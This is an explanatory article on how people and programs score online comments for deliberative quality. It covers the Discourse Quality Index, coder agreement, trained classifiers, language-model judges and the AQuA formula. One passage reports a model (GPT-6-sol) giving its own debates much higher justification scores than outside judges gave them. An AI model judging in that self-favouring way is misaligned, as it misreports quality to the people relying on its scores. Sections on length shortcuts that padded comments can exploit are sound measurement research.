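# Scoring user comments for deliberative quality, and what happens when the score is rewarded

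## What deliberative quality is and how people code it by hand

Deliberative quality is the degree to which a discussion, or one contribution to it, meets political theorists' standard for deliberation. That standard is a respectful exchange of reasons among people who may disagree, aimed at a decision or a better-founded view. Political scientists began to measure deliberative quality in the late 1990s by using written rules to label newspaper articles, records of mediation meetings and, later, parliamentary speeches. Programs now label online comments in a similar way, and some platforms use the results to decide which comments readers see first.

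Two invented comments show why deliberative quality is hard to code by hand. Suppose a town council wants to close Mill Street to through traffic. Dana, a resident, objects that this would make it harder to get a sick father to the dialysis clinic, and two more comments follow.

> The council should close Mill Street to through traffic. Drivers cut through it to avoid the lights on the ring road, so a barrier at the north end would take away their reason to come, and fewer cars would pass the crossing while children are using it. Shopkeepers would gain too. Shoppers linger in a street without traffic, and those who linger spend more. The whole town would be better off with a centre people can walk in.

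> Dana, does your father go by car or on the hospital minibus? I hadn't thought about patients.

Which contribution is better depends on the deliberative value, meaning what people want a discussion for. Someone who wants a well-founded decision may prefer the long comment because it gives the council two worked-out reasons, though its author could have written it without reading anyone else's comments. The question to Dana proposes nothing, but it may be better for someone who wants everyone to get a fair hearing, because its author read the objection and took it seriously. The answer might also change the plan, since a barrier can open for a minibus.

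Researchers usually split deliberative quality into dimensions, and three recur in work on comments. Rationality means giving reasons, civility means treating others with respect, and reciprocity means responding to what others said. The long comment is strong on rationality but has no reciprocity, and the reverse is true of the question to Dana. Both are civil. According to *AI and Deliberation* (Friess, Weinmann and Warné, 2025), theorists want respect so that people can speak without fear of attack, reasons so that others can challenge a claim, and replies so that participants can learn from each other and change their minds. That paper and *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) both add equality, the same real chance for everyone to take part. Studies of single comments leave equality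 out because nobody can tell from one comment who never got to write.

The standard comes largely from the discourse ethics of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In *Measuring Political Deliberation*, Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003) summarise his view that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect accepts its consequences, including side effects. No authority can impose that acceptance, so people have to reach it by giving reasons and criticising each other's. This requires that anyone may take part and that speakers justify their claims, consider the common good, respect each other, try for agreement and mean what they say. Habermas intended this as an ideal, and Bächtiger, Steenbergen and colleagues (2010) wrote that cases close to it seem to be rare.

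### The Discourse Quality Index

Steenbergen and colleagues turned these rules into the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which trained coders use to rate political speech. They dropped sincerity because a coder cannot observe it. They tested the index on a debate about women's issues in the British House of Commons in February 1998, which lasted about five hours.

A coder using the DQI first looks for a demand, meaning a proposal about what someone should or should not decide. Comments without a demand, such as clarifying questions, are not coded, so the question to Dana gets no score rather than a low one.

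When a speaker makes a demand, the coder works through seven categories. The first, participation, records whether an interruption disturbed the speaker. Two cover justification: how complete it is, and whether it appeals to group interests or to the common good. Three cover respect for the groups a policy would help, for other people's demands and for counterarguments. The last, constructive politics, records attempts at compromise. Politeness is not a category. According to the paper, it often follows from a legislative chamber's code of conduct and reveals little about genuine respect.

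The level of justification has four steps:

| Code | What the coder finds | Example from the Commons debate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A demand without a reason | Cheryl Gillan asks for continued support for a fair-play programme and does not explain why |
| 1 | A reason with no link to the demand, or only an illustration | Jacqui Lait suggests that parents who need no receipts could spend their childcare allowance on washing machines |
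| 2 | One reason with a complete link | David Rendel argues that taxing men and women separately helps abused women find the courage to leave |
| 3 | Two or more complete justifications | Beverly Hughes gives three reasons why family-friendly employment policies should extend to fathers |

The long comment about Mill Street contains a demand, so the coder goes on to code it. It gets a 1 for participation because nobody interrupted the commenter, as nearly everything on a comment page would. For the level of justification, the coder checks each link in the reasoning. The commenter argues that a barrier would remove the shortcut, so drivers would stop coming and fewer cars would pass the children. The commenter also argues that shoppers would linger and therefore spend more. Both inferences are complete, so the code is 3. On content, the comment gets the code for group interests because it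 mentions children and shopkeepers. Its last sentence also gets it the code for the common good, since the scheme allows both at once.

The codes for respect are odd. The author neither praises nor criticizes the groups the comment would help, so respect for groups is 1, "implicit". The author also doesn't mention Dana's demand that the street stay open, and this gets a 1 too, because the rules count silence as implicit respect. But the author ignores Dana's counterargument about the trip to the clinic, and the code for ignoring a counterargument is 0. Constructive politics is also 0, because the author proposes no compromise.

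The index is the sum of the categories that correlate with one another. For the Commons debate, Steenbergen and colleagues added the level of justification, respect for groups and a yes-or-no mark for any appeal to the common good, giving a scale from 0 to 6. The long comment scores 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, above the average speech's 3.98. For ten speeches they also computed a version that includes respect for counterarguments and runs up to 9. The long comment still scores 5 on this version, well below those speeches' average of 6.6, because respect for counterarguments is the only category in which ignoring Dana lowers the score.

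The researchers left respect for demands out of both sums. In the nine speeches that allowed a full comparison, it was negatively related to the other categories, and speakers who justified more showed less respect for rival demands. Nine speeches is a very small sample, and the researchers could only guess that Britain's competitive politics or the recent election contributed to this pattern.

It is also unclear how good a score of 5 is. Bächtiger and Lindell note that research has not produced thresholds for high and low deliberative quality, and Kies (2022), in *Online Deliberative Matrix*, treats the meaning of such scores as dependent on context. Bächtiger, who helped design the DQI, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs (2022) count the substance of arguments among its blind spots. For example, the long comment would keep its 3 for justification even if a traffic survey showed that most cars on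 Mill Street belong to people who live there. According to the Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki's *Bachtiger* entry, a 2009 revision lets a speaker also reach the top level for justification by examining a single reason in depth from several viewpoints.

### Whether two coders agree

A code is of little use if a second person applying the same rules to the same text would have chosen another. Two of the DQI's designers, Jürg Steiner and Marco Steenbergen, coded the Commons debate separately. They made 504 judgements each and agreed on 461, or 91.5 percent. That figure somewhat overstates the scheme's reliability, because on three of the nine judgements per speech, every speech got the same code, which made agreement easy. Without those three, they agreed on 293 out of 336, or 87 percent. On the level of justification, which is the core of rationality, they agreed on 41 speeches out of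 56, or 73 percent.

Percent agreement has a deeper fault. When nearly every text deserves the same label, two coders will agree most of the time even if neither can recognise the exception. Steenbergen and colleagues therefore also reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Much research on comments uses a relative of it, Krippendorff's alpha, which also copes with more than two coders and with gaps in the data:

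alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement. At 0 the coders did no better than if someone had shuffled their labels.

Coders can agree on almost every comment and still have an alpha of zero. Berg, Fagerholm and Strandberg studied 565 comments on the site of Svenska Yle, the Swedish-language branch of Finland's public broadcaster, in *Quality User-Generated Content?* (2024). In their last reliability test, two coders labelled the same 38 comments. The coders agreed 97 percent of the time on incivility toward other commenters, but alpha was 0.000.

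Agreement of 97 percent means the coders agreed on 37 of 38 comments, and only one of them called the remaining comment uncivil. That makes one "uncivil" label among 76, so two labels drawn at random would differ with a probability of 2 in 76, or 1 in 38. The coders also disagreed on 1 comment in 38, so observed disagreement equals expected disagreement and alpha is 1 − 1 = 0. If both had marked just one other comment as uncivil, the same 97 percent agreement would have given an alpha of 0.658. Alpha was 0 because uncivil comments were so rare in the sample. Yle's staff check comments before publication, and the sample contained too little incivility to show whether the coders could recognize it.

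Alpha was 0.737 for reciprocity but only 0.573 for argumentation, even after three rounds of testing and rewritten instructions. Coders agreed on argumentation 74 percent of the time, nearly the same share as for justification in the Commons. In both studies, two coders who knew the rules disagreed about one time in four on how well a text was argued.

In *Textual indicators of deliberative dialogue*, Gillespie and Goddard (2023) collected 123 text-based measures from 67 studies of online dialogue and rated their reliability as middling to low. Measures of civility and rationality did match the concepts they were meant to capture. Criterion validity, which is how well a measure agrees with an independent standard, was low.

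### Constructiveness and listening

Work on news comments often uses a looser label, constructiveness. A constructive comment is relevant, is specific or well reasoned, and adds something to the discussion. (In the DQI, "constructive politics" means the search for compromise.) Constructiveness demands less than deliberation does, because the author doesn't have to respond to anyone. For example, a bus driver who writes that the number 14 cannot turn at the north end of Mill Street adds a useful fact without engaging with other commenters.

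Deliberative quality requires more than the absence of insults. A comment like "Great idea, about time!" is inoffensive but adds nothing, and a rude comment may contain the one fact the council lacks. Berg and colleagues found almost no incivility in the Yle comments, yet 23 percent contained no argument, about 43 percent did not interact with any other comment, and 89 percent showed no appreciation of anyone else's view. Only one of the 565 comments showed explicit signs that its author had been persuaded by someone else's argument.

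Those figures cover only what people wrote. Somebody may read Dana's objection, think about it for a day and never reply. Scudder (2022), in *Measuring Democratic Listening*, criticizes existing measures for lumping "not responding" together with "not listening", and proposes a Listening Quality Index to separate them. According to Choucair (2025), in *Mapping and Measuring Listening in Public Communication Settings*, the index combines what an observer can find in the talk with reports from the listeners and speakers, including whether the speakers felt heard. Scudder ranks the components instead of averaging them, borrowing the idea of lexical priority from the philosopher John Rawls. A lower component matters only between cases that tie on the higher ones, so a high mark on it cannot make up for failure on a higher one.

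On this approach, someone would have to ask Dana whether she felt that anyone had read the objection with care. Whoever wrote the long comment may have done so without Dana feeling that anyone had.

Scudder's paper is conceptual and mainly proposes a measure rather than testing one. Self-reports also have problems. People can fake listening, and Collins (2022) reports in *When listening is spoken* that perceptions of it are often inaccurate. Evidence that feeling heard matters comes mostly from outside politics. In *The Evidentiary Basis for Political Listening*, Vogel and Gastil pooled 50 studies of its effects, none of them in a political setting.

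### Whose way of talking earns the points

The political theorists Iris Marion Young and Lynn Sanders objected to the standard itself. According to Scudder (2015), both argue that admitting only rational argument favours people who already hold power, including white men, and excludes groups that rely on emotional speech or rhetoric. Sanders (1997) conceded that opposing deliberation "seems irrational", but argued that deliberation needs a background of equality, which it cannot create by itself, and can make things worse without it.

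Under the DQI's rules, a personal story can score lower than a formal argument even when its point is clear. Suppose Dana had written: "They shut the street for a week last winter. Dad missed two sessions and ended up in hospital." Most readers would understand what this implies for the barrier. But a conclusion supported only by an illustration gets a 1 for justification, while the long comment, with its tidy inferences, gets a 3. A generous coder could raise Dana's score to 2, because the rules allow for implicit links that everybody plainly understands. Her comment would still rank below the long one, whose author may just be used to writing reports for work.

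Young proposed widening the standard to include greeting (acknowledging the other person before giving any reasons), rhetoric and storytelling alongside argument. In a line that Berg and colleagues quote, Young says democratic talk should not confine itself to "polite, orderly, dispassionate, gentlemanly argument". The theorist John Dryzek would also admit humour, testimony and even gossip, but not threats or deception. Under the wider standard, the question to Dana finally gets some credit, because it addresses Dana by name and its writer admits to having overlooked patients.

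Coders can work with a wider standard of deliberative quality that includes personal stories and emotional expression. When Berg and colleagues had comments coded for personal stories, agreement was higher (an alpha of 0.789) than for argumentation, though the test sample contained only a handful of stories. In the full set, 3 percent of comments shared a personal experience. Emotional expression was also rare. Berg and colleagues suspect this was because their coding was strict and because Yle's moderators may have removed such comments before publication.

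None of this determines how much a story should count relative to a reason. A scheme that reports each dimension separately can leave that open, but combining them into a single total requires an answer. AQuA, a score published in 2024, uses a weighted sum of twenty features of a comment, so Young's objection then applies to the choice of weights.

### Comment, exchange and effect

These measures differ partly in what they measure. Bitonti and Gherghina, in *Conceptualising and measuring deliberative quality*, review the available tools and find that they differ in their norms, design and level of analysis, which makes results hard to compare. For user comments, it helps to distinguish between the features of a single comment, the properties of an exchange and the effects on its participants.

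A coder can identify a reason, an insult or a personal story from a single comment, but has to read the exchange to judge whether a reply answers the point. In the Commons debate, Robert Syms told Jane Griffiths that the position of women had improved over the past twenty years. Griffiths answered that anyone who saw reason for complacency was wrong. Steenbergen and colleagues classed her answer as ignoring the counterargument because she never addressed the claim about improvement. Without Syms's remark, her answer looks like a response to an opponent.

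Exchanges also have virtues that no single contribution has. Goddard (2024) argues in *Assessing the quality of online dialogue* that a good dialogue may include breaches of its norms, as long as the participants repair them. An insult followed by an apology can be part of a good conversation, but a coder who sees only the insult will mark it down.

A researcher has to ask people to learn about a discussion's effects, such as whether Dana felt heard or whether anybody in town now has a better-founded view of the barrier. Some researchers do this with surveys before and after a discussion, which is how the Deliberative Reason Index (a measure taken on whole groups) works.

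A score for a single comment measures only the features of that comment. It can reflect that the author names Dana, but the text alone does not show whether the question addresses Dana's point, let alone what Dana thought of it. Averaging over a thread does not help, because fifty comments like the long one would produce an excellent mean even if the fifty people never answered each other. A human coder who reads the whole thread can notice this, but a program that receives one comment at a time cannot.

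## How programs learn to score comments, and how far they agree with human coders

Developers use two kinds of program to score comments. Classifiers, which came first, learn which features of a text go with which label from thousands of comments that people have already labelled. A language-model judge is a general language model that developers give the coders' written instructions and ask for a score. Researchers check both kinds in much the same way, by comparing the program's scores with people's.

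### From labelled comments to a score

Suppose a newspaper wants to find comments that tell a personal story, like the one about Dana's father missing two dialysis sessions. Coders first label a few thousand old comments as "story" or "no story". The developers split these into three parts. The classifier learns from the largest part, the training set. The developers use the second, the validation set, to compare versions of the classifier and pick the best. They hold back the third, the test set, for a final check on unseen comments, because a classifier can do well on its training comments by memorising them.

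During training, the program repeatedly predicts a label for a comment, compares it with the coder's label and adjusts its internal weights slightly to reduce the error. In older classifiers, the weights belong to features that the developers chose, such as the number of words or the presence of "because". Newer classifiers start from a language model that has already processed a large amount of text, and training adjusts the model's own weights. Developers don't have to define how to recognize a story, for example, but it is hard to tell what the classifier bases its labels on.

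The program usually outputs a number between 0 and 1. To turn it into a label, the developers choose a threshold, say 0.5, and the program flags every comment that scores above it. Then they run the program on the test set and count how often its labels match those of the human coders.

Berg and colleagues found personal experiences in 3 percent of the Yle comments, so take a test set of 1,000 comments of which 30 contain a story. An invented classifier might do this:

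| | Coders found a story | Coders found no story |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the comment | 20 hits | 20 false alarms |
| Classifier passes over it | 10 misses | 950 correct rejections |

Half of the 40 flagged comments really are stories, so precision is 0.50. The classifier found 20 of the 30 stories, so recall is 0.67. The F1 score combines the two in a way that stays low if either is low:

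F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.57

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A stricter threshold might flag only 15 comments and be right about 12 of them, for a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.53. A looser one might catch 27 of the 30 stories but flag 100 comments, for an F1 of 0.42. The original threshold has the best F1, but a newspaper that wants to put stories at the top of the page might still prefer the strict one, since all readers could see every false alarm. A site that only sorts its comments can skip the threshold and sort by the raw number.

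A program that always answers "no story" labels about 970 of 1,000 comments correctly, or 97 percent. The classifier in the table has about the same accuracy, even though it finds two thirds of the stories and the first program finds none.

Researchers often report a weighted F1, which has nearly the same fault. It averages the F1 for "story" and the F1 for "no story", weighting each by how common the label is. The do-nothing program has an F1 of 0 on "story" and 0.985 on "no story", so its weighted F1 is 0.97 × 0.985 + 0.03 × 0 = 0.96, almost the same as the real classifier's 0.97. A macro F1 counts both labels equally and shows a much larger difference, with 0.49 for the do-nothing program and 0.78 for the classifier. An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing which average it is and what a program with no skill would get. This matters even more for a score like AQuA, which needs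 a separate prediction for each of its features.

### What the trained classifiers achieved

Falk and Lapesa (2022), in *Scaling up Discourse Quality Annotation for Political Science*, trained classifiers to predict DQI codes. They used 910 examples from Europolis, a 2009 event in Brussels where small groups of people from several countries discussed immigration through interpreters. Political scientists had already coded the speeches with an updated version of the DQI. Falk and Lapesa machine-translated the French and German examples into English.

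That is not much to learn from, and the codes were unevenly distributed. On respect, 657 of 862 speeches had the middle code, "implicit". A program that always gave this code would be right 76 percent of the time. Falk and Lapesa reported macro F1, on which such a program scores only 0.29. They also rotated the split five times so that every speech was in the test set once.

| Dimension | Always the commonest code | Text complexity and sentiment | Language model adjusted on the speeches | The same, with altered copies added |
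|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Common good | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Interactivity | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Respect | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Interactivity here means whether a speaker refers to what other participants said, so it is close to reciprocity. The last column shows the effect of adding training examples for rare codes. Falk and Lapesa made ten altered copies of each speech by deleting, inserting and swapping words or replacing them with synonyms, and they added copies to the training set until all codes were equally common. This helped a lot with interactivity, where only 40 speeches referred negatively to another participant. It slightly hurt justification, and they suggest this may be because the alterations damaged the text. That seems plausible, since swapping two words usually leaves a rude comment rude but may break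 the link between a reason and its conclusion.

These are good results for so small a dataset, but there were only 40 negative references in all, about eight in each test set, so a couple of errors would change the figure noticeably. The training and test speeches also came from the same event and coding project, so the classifier may have learned that team's habits along with the general idea of a justification.

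Napoles, Pappu and Tetreault (2017) scored whole threads in *Automatically Identifying Good Conversations Online (Yes, They Do Exist!)*, looking for engaging, respectful or informative conversations under Yahoo News articles. They trained classifiers on 2,130 labelled threads and tested them on 100. The best classifier used the words and grammar of the comments, facts about the commenters, and another program's predictions about each comment, such as whether it was persuasive or off topic. It reached an F1 of 0.73, against 0.42 for random guessing.

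In one side experiment, they gave a classifier the human coders' labels for every comment in a thread, so that errors in automatic comment labeling could not affect the result, and asked it to judge the whole thread. It reached an F1 of 0.70 on one set of 100 threads and 0.60 on another. The samples are small, but the comment labels were evidently not enough to determine whether the conversation was good.

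Work on constructiveness had far more text to draw on. The SFU Opinion and Comments Corpus (SOCC) holds 663,173 comments on opinion pieces that the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail* published from 2012 to 2016. Only 1,043 had labels at first. For *Classifying Constructive Comments*, Kolhatkar, Thain and colleagues (2020) paid crowd workers to label 12,000 SOCC comments, which became the Constructive Comments Corpus (C3). Each worker read the article and the comment, noted the comment's constructive and non-constructive characteristics, and then labeled it constructive or not.

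All 12,000 comments in C3 are top-level, so a classifier trained on it learns nothing from replies like the question to Dana, and reciprocity can play little part in its scores. Leaving out replies is reasonable for a newspaper looking for good responses to its articles, but it makes "constructive" a poor substitute for "deliberative".

An earlier study, *Using New York Times Picks to Identify Constructive Comments* (Kolhatkar and Taboada, 2017), trained classifiers on two sets of comments. The constructive examples were 15,079 comments that New York Times moderators had chosen to highlight, and the unconstructive ones were 15,950 comments from Yahoo News threads that coders had called unconstructive. The best classifier reached an F1 of 0.84 on 1,121 comments from *The Globe and Mail* that crowd workers had labelled. About 54 percent of these test comments were constructive, so a program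 that gave every comment the same label would have scored well below that.

### Length as a shortcut

Kolhatkar and Taboada also trained a classifier using only the number of words and sentences in a comment, the average word length and the average sentence length. It reached an F1 of 0.79 without access to the words themselves.

In their test data, constructive comments averaged 100 words and the others 24. A rule that labeled every comment over 60 words constructive, regardless of what it said, would pass the 78-word comment about Mill Street and fail the 17-word question to Dana.

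Length works as a measure because explaining something takes words. Editors also tend to pick longer comments. Kolhatkar and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Nicholas Diakopoulos in which New York Times Picks averaged 127 words and other comments 82. Oswald's *Automating the Analysis of Online Deliberation* compared simple automatic measures with manual coding of Reddit discussions about the 2020 wildfires in Australia and California. The discussions came from two communities, one that accepted the scientific consensus on climate change and one that was sceptical of it. Here too, longer comments tended to score higher on the manual measures of argumentation. Toxicity scores, which are a program's estimate of how rude or abusive a comment is, correlated with the manual measures of respect.

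Toxicity and length together give a deliberation score that is very easy to compute. In a dissertation that includes the Reddit study, Oswald reports that this combination corresponds to established indicators of deliberative quality, but concludes that no single measure captures the whole concept and that such measures can't replace in-depth coding. A score can correlate with an indicator across existing comments without measuring it, since pasting the same paragraph twice doubles a comment's length without adding a reason.

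Toxicity is a poor substitute for length as a predictor, at least of constructiveness. In Kolhatkar and Taboada's *Constructive Language in News Comments*, about 18 percent of the constructive comments were toxic, compared with about 21 percent of the others. Removing the toxic comments would therefore barely change the proportion that were constructive.

Kolhatkar and colleagues found that simple models of constructiveness rely so heavily on comment length that they are "trivially tricked", and they treated this as a defect to fix. They compared several designs to see whether each one's errors depended on length. Two kinds of neural network did well: convolutional networks, which look for informative patterns in short stretches of words, and transformers, the design behind today's language models. Both represent a comment in a way that does not depend directly on its length, and the best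 of them worked about as well on short comments as on long ones.

This is progress, because a short, pointed comment has a fair chance when errors are spread evenly across comment lengths. But the test used comments people had written for ordinary reasons, so it does not guarantee that the classifier would correctly score a comment someone had padded on purpose. Classifiers may also rely on shortcuts other than length. Kolhatkar and Taboada got an F1 of 0.68 just by counting the names of people, places and institutions.

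### Language models as judges

A language-model judge needs no training on labelled comments, but people still have to label some to check its scores. A few dozen can seem enough, though confidence in the results then depends on how much one trusts such a small sample.

In *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to rate statements in transcripts from Stanford's online deliberation platform, where small groups meet by video and an automated moderator gives each speaker up to 45 seconds. GPT-4 received the topic, everything said so far on that agenda item and the statement to judge. It rated from 1 to 5 how far it agreed that the statement gave supporting examples or anecdotes, offered something new, built on earlier statements, and raised points likely to improve the discussion that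 followed.

Eight research assistants rated the same 30 statements. They agreed only moderately with one another, from 0.45 for novelty to 0.61 for building on earlier statements, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers treated the average of the other assistants' ratings as the right answer and compared how close GPT-4 and the remaining assistants came to it. GPT-4 beat single assistants more often than not on all four questions. The average of two assistants' ratings beat GPT-4 on examples and anecdotes but lost on the rest, and the average of three beat it on everything.

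Doing better than one person shows little when people disagree this much. Three assistants did better than one because averaging cancels out individual quirks. Averaging repeated ratings from GPT-4 would not cancel its quirks, because it gave nearly the same rating when asked again about the same statement. Its ratings for examples and anecdotes were on average 0.64 points below the assistants', while its ratings for improving the discussion were 0.31 above. The researchers suggest correcting for such gaps, which is easy if the gap is constant but hard to do from 30 statements if it varies.

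The assistants also rated GPT-4's marks together with its one-sentence reasons, without knowing their source, and preferred them to those of their human colleagues. This preference may reflect GPT-4's skill at writing reasons as much as the quality of its marks. GPT-4 was still attractive because scoring a 45-minute session cost under $4, and the researchers went on to score thousands of contributions with it.

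### Models that agree with each other

More recent work partly replaces human coders with several models. In *From DQI to C-DQI*, Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026) had language models write scoring rules and apply them to 100 transcripts of committee meetings in the Israeli parliament, the Knesset. One set of rules, or codebook, was the original DQI with small adaptations. Another used categories that a model proposed after reading academic papers on deliberation. Others came from a model that read ten Knesset transcripts but no theory, and a hybrid drew on both the papers and the transcripts. Six models then scored every meeting in segments of up to 1,500 words.

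The six models agreed most when scoring with the codebooks that came from transcripts, where Krippendorff's alpha was 0.57 to 0.58. Alpha was 0.49 for the theory-based codebook, 0.46 for the hybrid and 0.40 for the DQI. On the DQI's level of justification it was 0.08, barely above chance. These figures are based on scores averaged over whole meetings. Averaging smooths out many stray judgements, so agreement about a single contribution could well be lower.

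Shizgal and colleagues see the result as support for codebooks that come from data. It could also mean that the categories in those codebooks are easier to score. Level of justification and reciprocity appear only in the codebooks with a theoretical source. The codebooks drawn from transcripts alone have categories such as procedural decorum (whether people wait their turn and don't shout), which in one codebook reached the highest alpha of all, 0.83. The designers of the DQI left politeness out on purpose. Models agree easily about politeness, but that doesn't make it a better measure of deliberation.

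Because agreement does not establish validity, the researchers also compared each codebook's scores with an independent measure. For this measure, another model, OpenAI's GPT-6-luna, marked 36,341 three-turn exchanges as good or bad deliberation. All the codebooks ranked the meetings in a broadly similar order to this measure, with rank correlations from 0.59 to 0.66, and the theory-based codebook came closest. To check GPT-6-luna against human judgment, the researchers took 162 exchanges labelled by experts, removed those on which two experts disagreed, and used 50 of the rest. The model matched the experts 82 percent of the time. The evidence that the scores are valid therefore depends on a model whose agreement with people was tested only on exchanges without expert disagreement.

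*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) provides a direct check on how far agreement between models can stand in for agreement with people. In the study, copies of OpenAI's GPT-6-sol played Korean citizens and debated policy in groups of six. Two models from other companies, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then scored all 630 turns from 35 debates on three DQI measures and on reciprocity. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises small disagreements less than large ones), was 0.71 for reciprocity and 0.27 for justification.

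Two of the researchers scored 105 of the same turns by hand, without seeing the models' marks. On those turns, agreement looked like this:

| Dimension | The two models | The two people | One person and one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.03 to 0.32 |
| Common good | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Respect | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.25 to 0.70 |
| Reciprocity | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.27 to 0.59 |

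In the reciprocity row, the models' agreement with each other is 0.80, but two people with the same rules, both native speakers of Korean, barely agreed. The models may apply the rule more consistently than people do, or they may share an idea of reciprocity that people don't have. We can't tell which from the models' scores alone, so the 0.80 doesn't prove that reciprocity is easy to recognise.

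Agreement on justification is poor for humans and models alike. One annotator's scores averaged 1.36 out of 3 and the other's 2.39, with both models in between. This fits earlier results from trained human coders, though two annotators and 105 machine-written turns are a small sample for comparison. It also affects how to interpret the earlier 0.74 on Europolis, because that classifier had hundreds of examples of how one team distinguished incomplete reasons from complete ones. A judge has only the written rule, which leaves much of that distinction undefined.

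Jang and colleagues also let GPT-6-sol score its own debates. It gave itself 2.75 out of 3 for justification, while the two outside models gave it 1.95. Its justification scores hardly agreed with theirs (a kappa of 0.11 with one and 0.08 with the other), and the researchers dropped it as a judge. The gap was much smaller on respect and reciprocity, and on the common good its scores were close to Gemini's.

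This looks like self-preference, a tendency of models to favour their own output. It could also be leniency, since GPT-6-sol scored only its own debates in this comparison and might give 2.75 to any fluent argument. For a comment section, the size of the gap matters more than its cause. If a site scores comments with the same model that commenters use to write them, comments drafted with it might get an unintended bonus.

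### Whose comments the programs misjudge

There is very little direct evidence on whether programs worsen the bias that Young and Sanders saw in the standard itself, partly because the data rarely record who wrote each comment. Kolhatkar and colleagues, for instance, had no information about who wrote the C3 comments, so nobody can use the corpus to compare error rates for men and women or for native and non-native speakers.

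Gelauff and colleagues chose 15 statements by men and 15 by women. GPT-4 scored both groups lower than the assistants had on examples and anecdotes and on novelty, and the gap was larger for men. On examples and anecdotes it was 0.77 points for men and 0.51 for women, and on novelty it was 0.62 and 0.21. Relative to the assistants' scores, GPT-4 also scored men slightly lower than women on building on earlier statements, but higher on improving the discussion. The researchers call the pattern more or less consistent across genders and say that 15 statements from each group are too few to rule out bias.

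This kind of test treats the human ratings as correct. If the assistants and the model undervalue a way of speaking equally, their scores will agree, and the test won't reveal the error, even with a large sample.

What the classifiers learn from gives better grounds for suspicion. In the Yahoo News classifier of Napoles and colleagues, the words that counted most heavily against a thread included "jews", "heterosexual" and "deporting". The researchers describe most of these words as charged or likely to appear in controversial contexts, and no doubt many of the threads were ugly. But a careful conversation about antisemitism or deportation would also start with a lower score, and the people most likely to have such a conversation are those it concerns. Kolhatkar and Taboada wanted native speakers to label their test comments, so they allowed only crowd workers from English-speaking countries.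 They trained on New York Times Picks, which according to the Diakopoulos study require a higher reading level than other comments. A commenter who writes simple English, or English as a second language, might well lose points as a result. None of these studies measured whether that happens.

The written rule can matter as much as the program. Under the DQI, Dana's story about the missed dialysis sessions gets only a 1 for justification, and a classifier that reproduces DQI codes perfectly will give it the same score. On the Stanford platform, GPT-4 had to judge whether a statement "includes examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point", which the researchers also called justification, so Dana's story would probably have scored well. Two programs could therefore each agree closely with their own coders on "justification" and still rank the same two comments in opposite orders.

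### What agreement with coders establishes

High agreement shows that a program can reproduce human coders' labels on text similar to its test set. How similar the text needs to be varies. The classifier trained on New York Times and Yahoo comments also did well on comments from a Canadian newspaper. But when Napoles and colleagues tested their Yahoo News classifier on debate forums, its F1 was 0.77, slightly below the 0.78 achieved by giving every thread the more common label. The same design reached 0.91 after training on forum threads. A newspaper that installs a published classifier therefore can't know how well it works on its own comments until it has labelled some of them and checked.

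A program can agree closely with human coders on a label that wasn't worth reproducing. None of these studies compared its scores with what people got out of a discussion. Gelauff and colleagues list the link between contribution quality and changes of opinion among the topics for future research.

It also does not show how well the program will do once people care about its output. The Europolis speeches date from 2009, the *Globe and Mail* comments from 2012 to 2016 and the Yahoo threads from April 2016. Some people whose comments became New York Times Picks may have hoped an editor would notice them, but none of these people were writing for a classifier. Those who wrote at length did so mostly because they had something to explain, and the programs' accuracy depends on that.

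## AQuA, a published score, worked through by hand

AQuA is a program that scores single comments for deliberative quality on a scale from 0 to 5. Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues published its formula, its twenty weights and the label counts behind them in *AQuA* (2024), so readers can work out by hand what it rewards. Other researchers have used it since. *Supporting Online Discussions* (2024) describes a module for the participation platform adhocracy+ that highlights comments above an AQuA threshold. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reports that discussions among language models score nearly as high on AQuA as human discussions.

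### From twenty features to one number

The data came from three German projects. The first, KODIE, contains 13,587 comments from the Facebook pages of four news outlets, including some that the outlets had hidden or deleted. The second, #meinfernsehen2021, was an online consultation about the future of public television. In both, trained coders rated each comment on questions such as whether it justifies at least one statement or insults anyone. The four-point scale ran from "clearly not present" to "clearly present", converted to 0 to 3 for AQuA. The coders agreed well, with an average alpha of 0.83 for KODIE and 0.74 for #meinfernsehen2021.

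The third project, CrowdAnno, asked crowd workers for an overall impression. Nine people judged whether a comment enriched the discussion, and the majority decided.

Behrendt and colleagues used the coders' labels for 13,069 comments to train and test twenty adapters, one for each feature. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to an existing language model, in this case multilingual BERT. Training changes only the extra weights, so all twenty adapters can share one underlying model. Nineteen features came from the coders' scheme for rationality, reciprocity and civility. The researchers added the twentieth, storytelling, because personal experience can also contribute to a discussion. This addition partly answers Young's objection.

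To decide how much each feature should count, the researchers calculated the correlation between the coders' ratings of that feature and the crowd's verdict, and used it as the feature's weight. Up to 1,742 comments had both. A correlation lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if comments with more of the feature were more often called enriching, and close to 0 if the feature and the verdict were barely related.

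To score a new comment, the program multiplies each adapter's prediction by its weight, adds up the results to get s, and rescales the sum:

AQuA = 5 × (s + 1.6693) ÷ 6.6586

The lowest possible s is −1.6693 and the highest is 4.9893, so the rescaling only maps this range onto 0 to 5. The table shows the most telling weights. Its last column is not in the paper but follows from the paper's weights and formula.

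| Feature | Weight | Change in score when the level goes from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes a solution | +0.395 | +0.891 |
| Justifies a statement | +0.290 | +0.653 |
| Refers to another user's person or characteristics | +0.211 | +0.476 |
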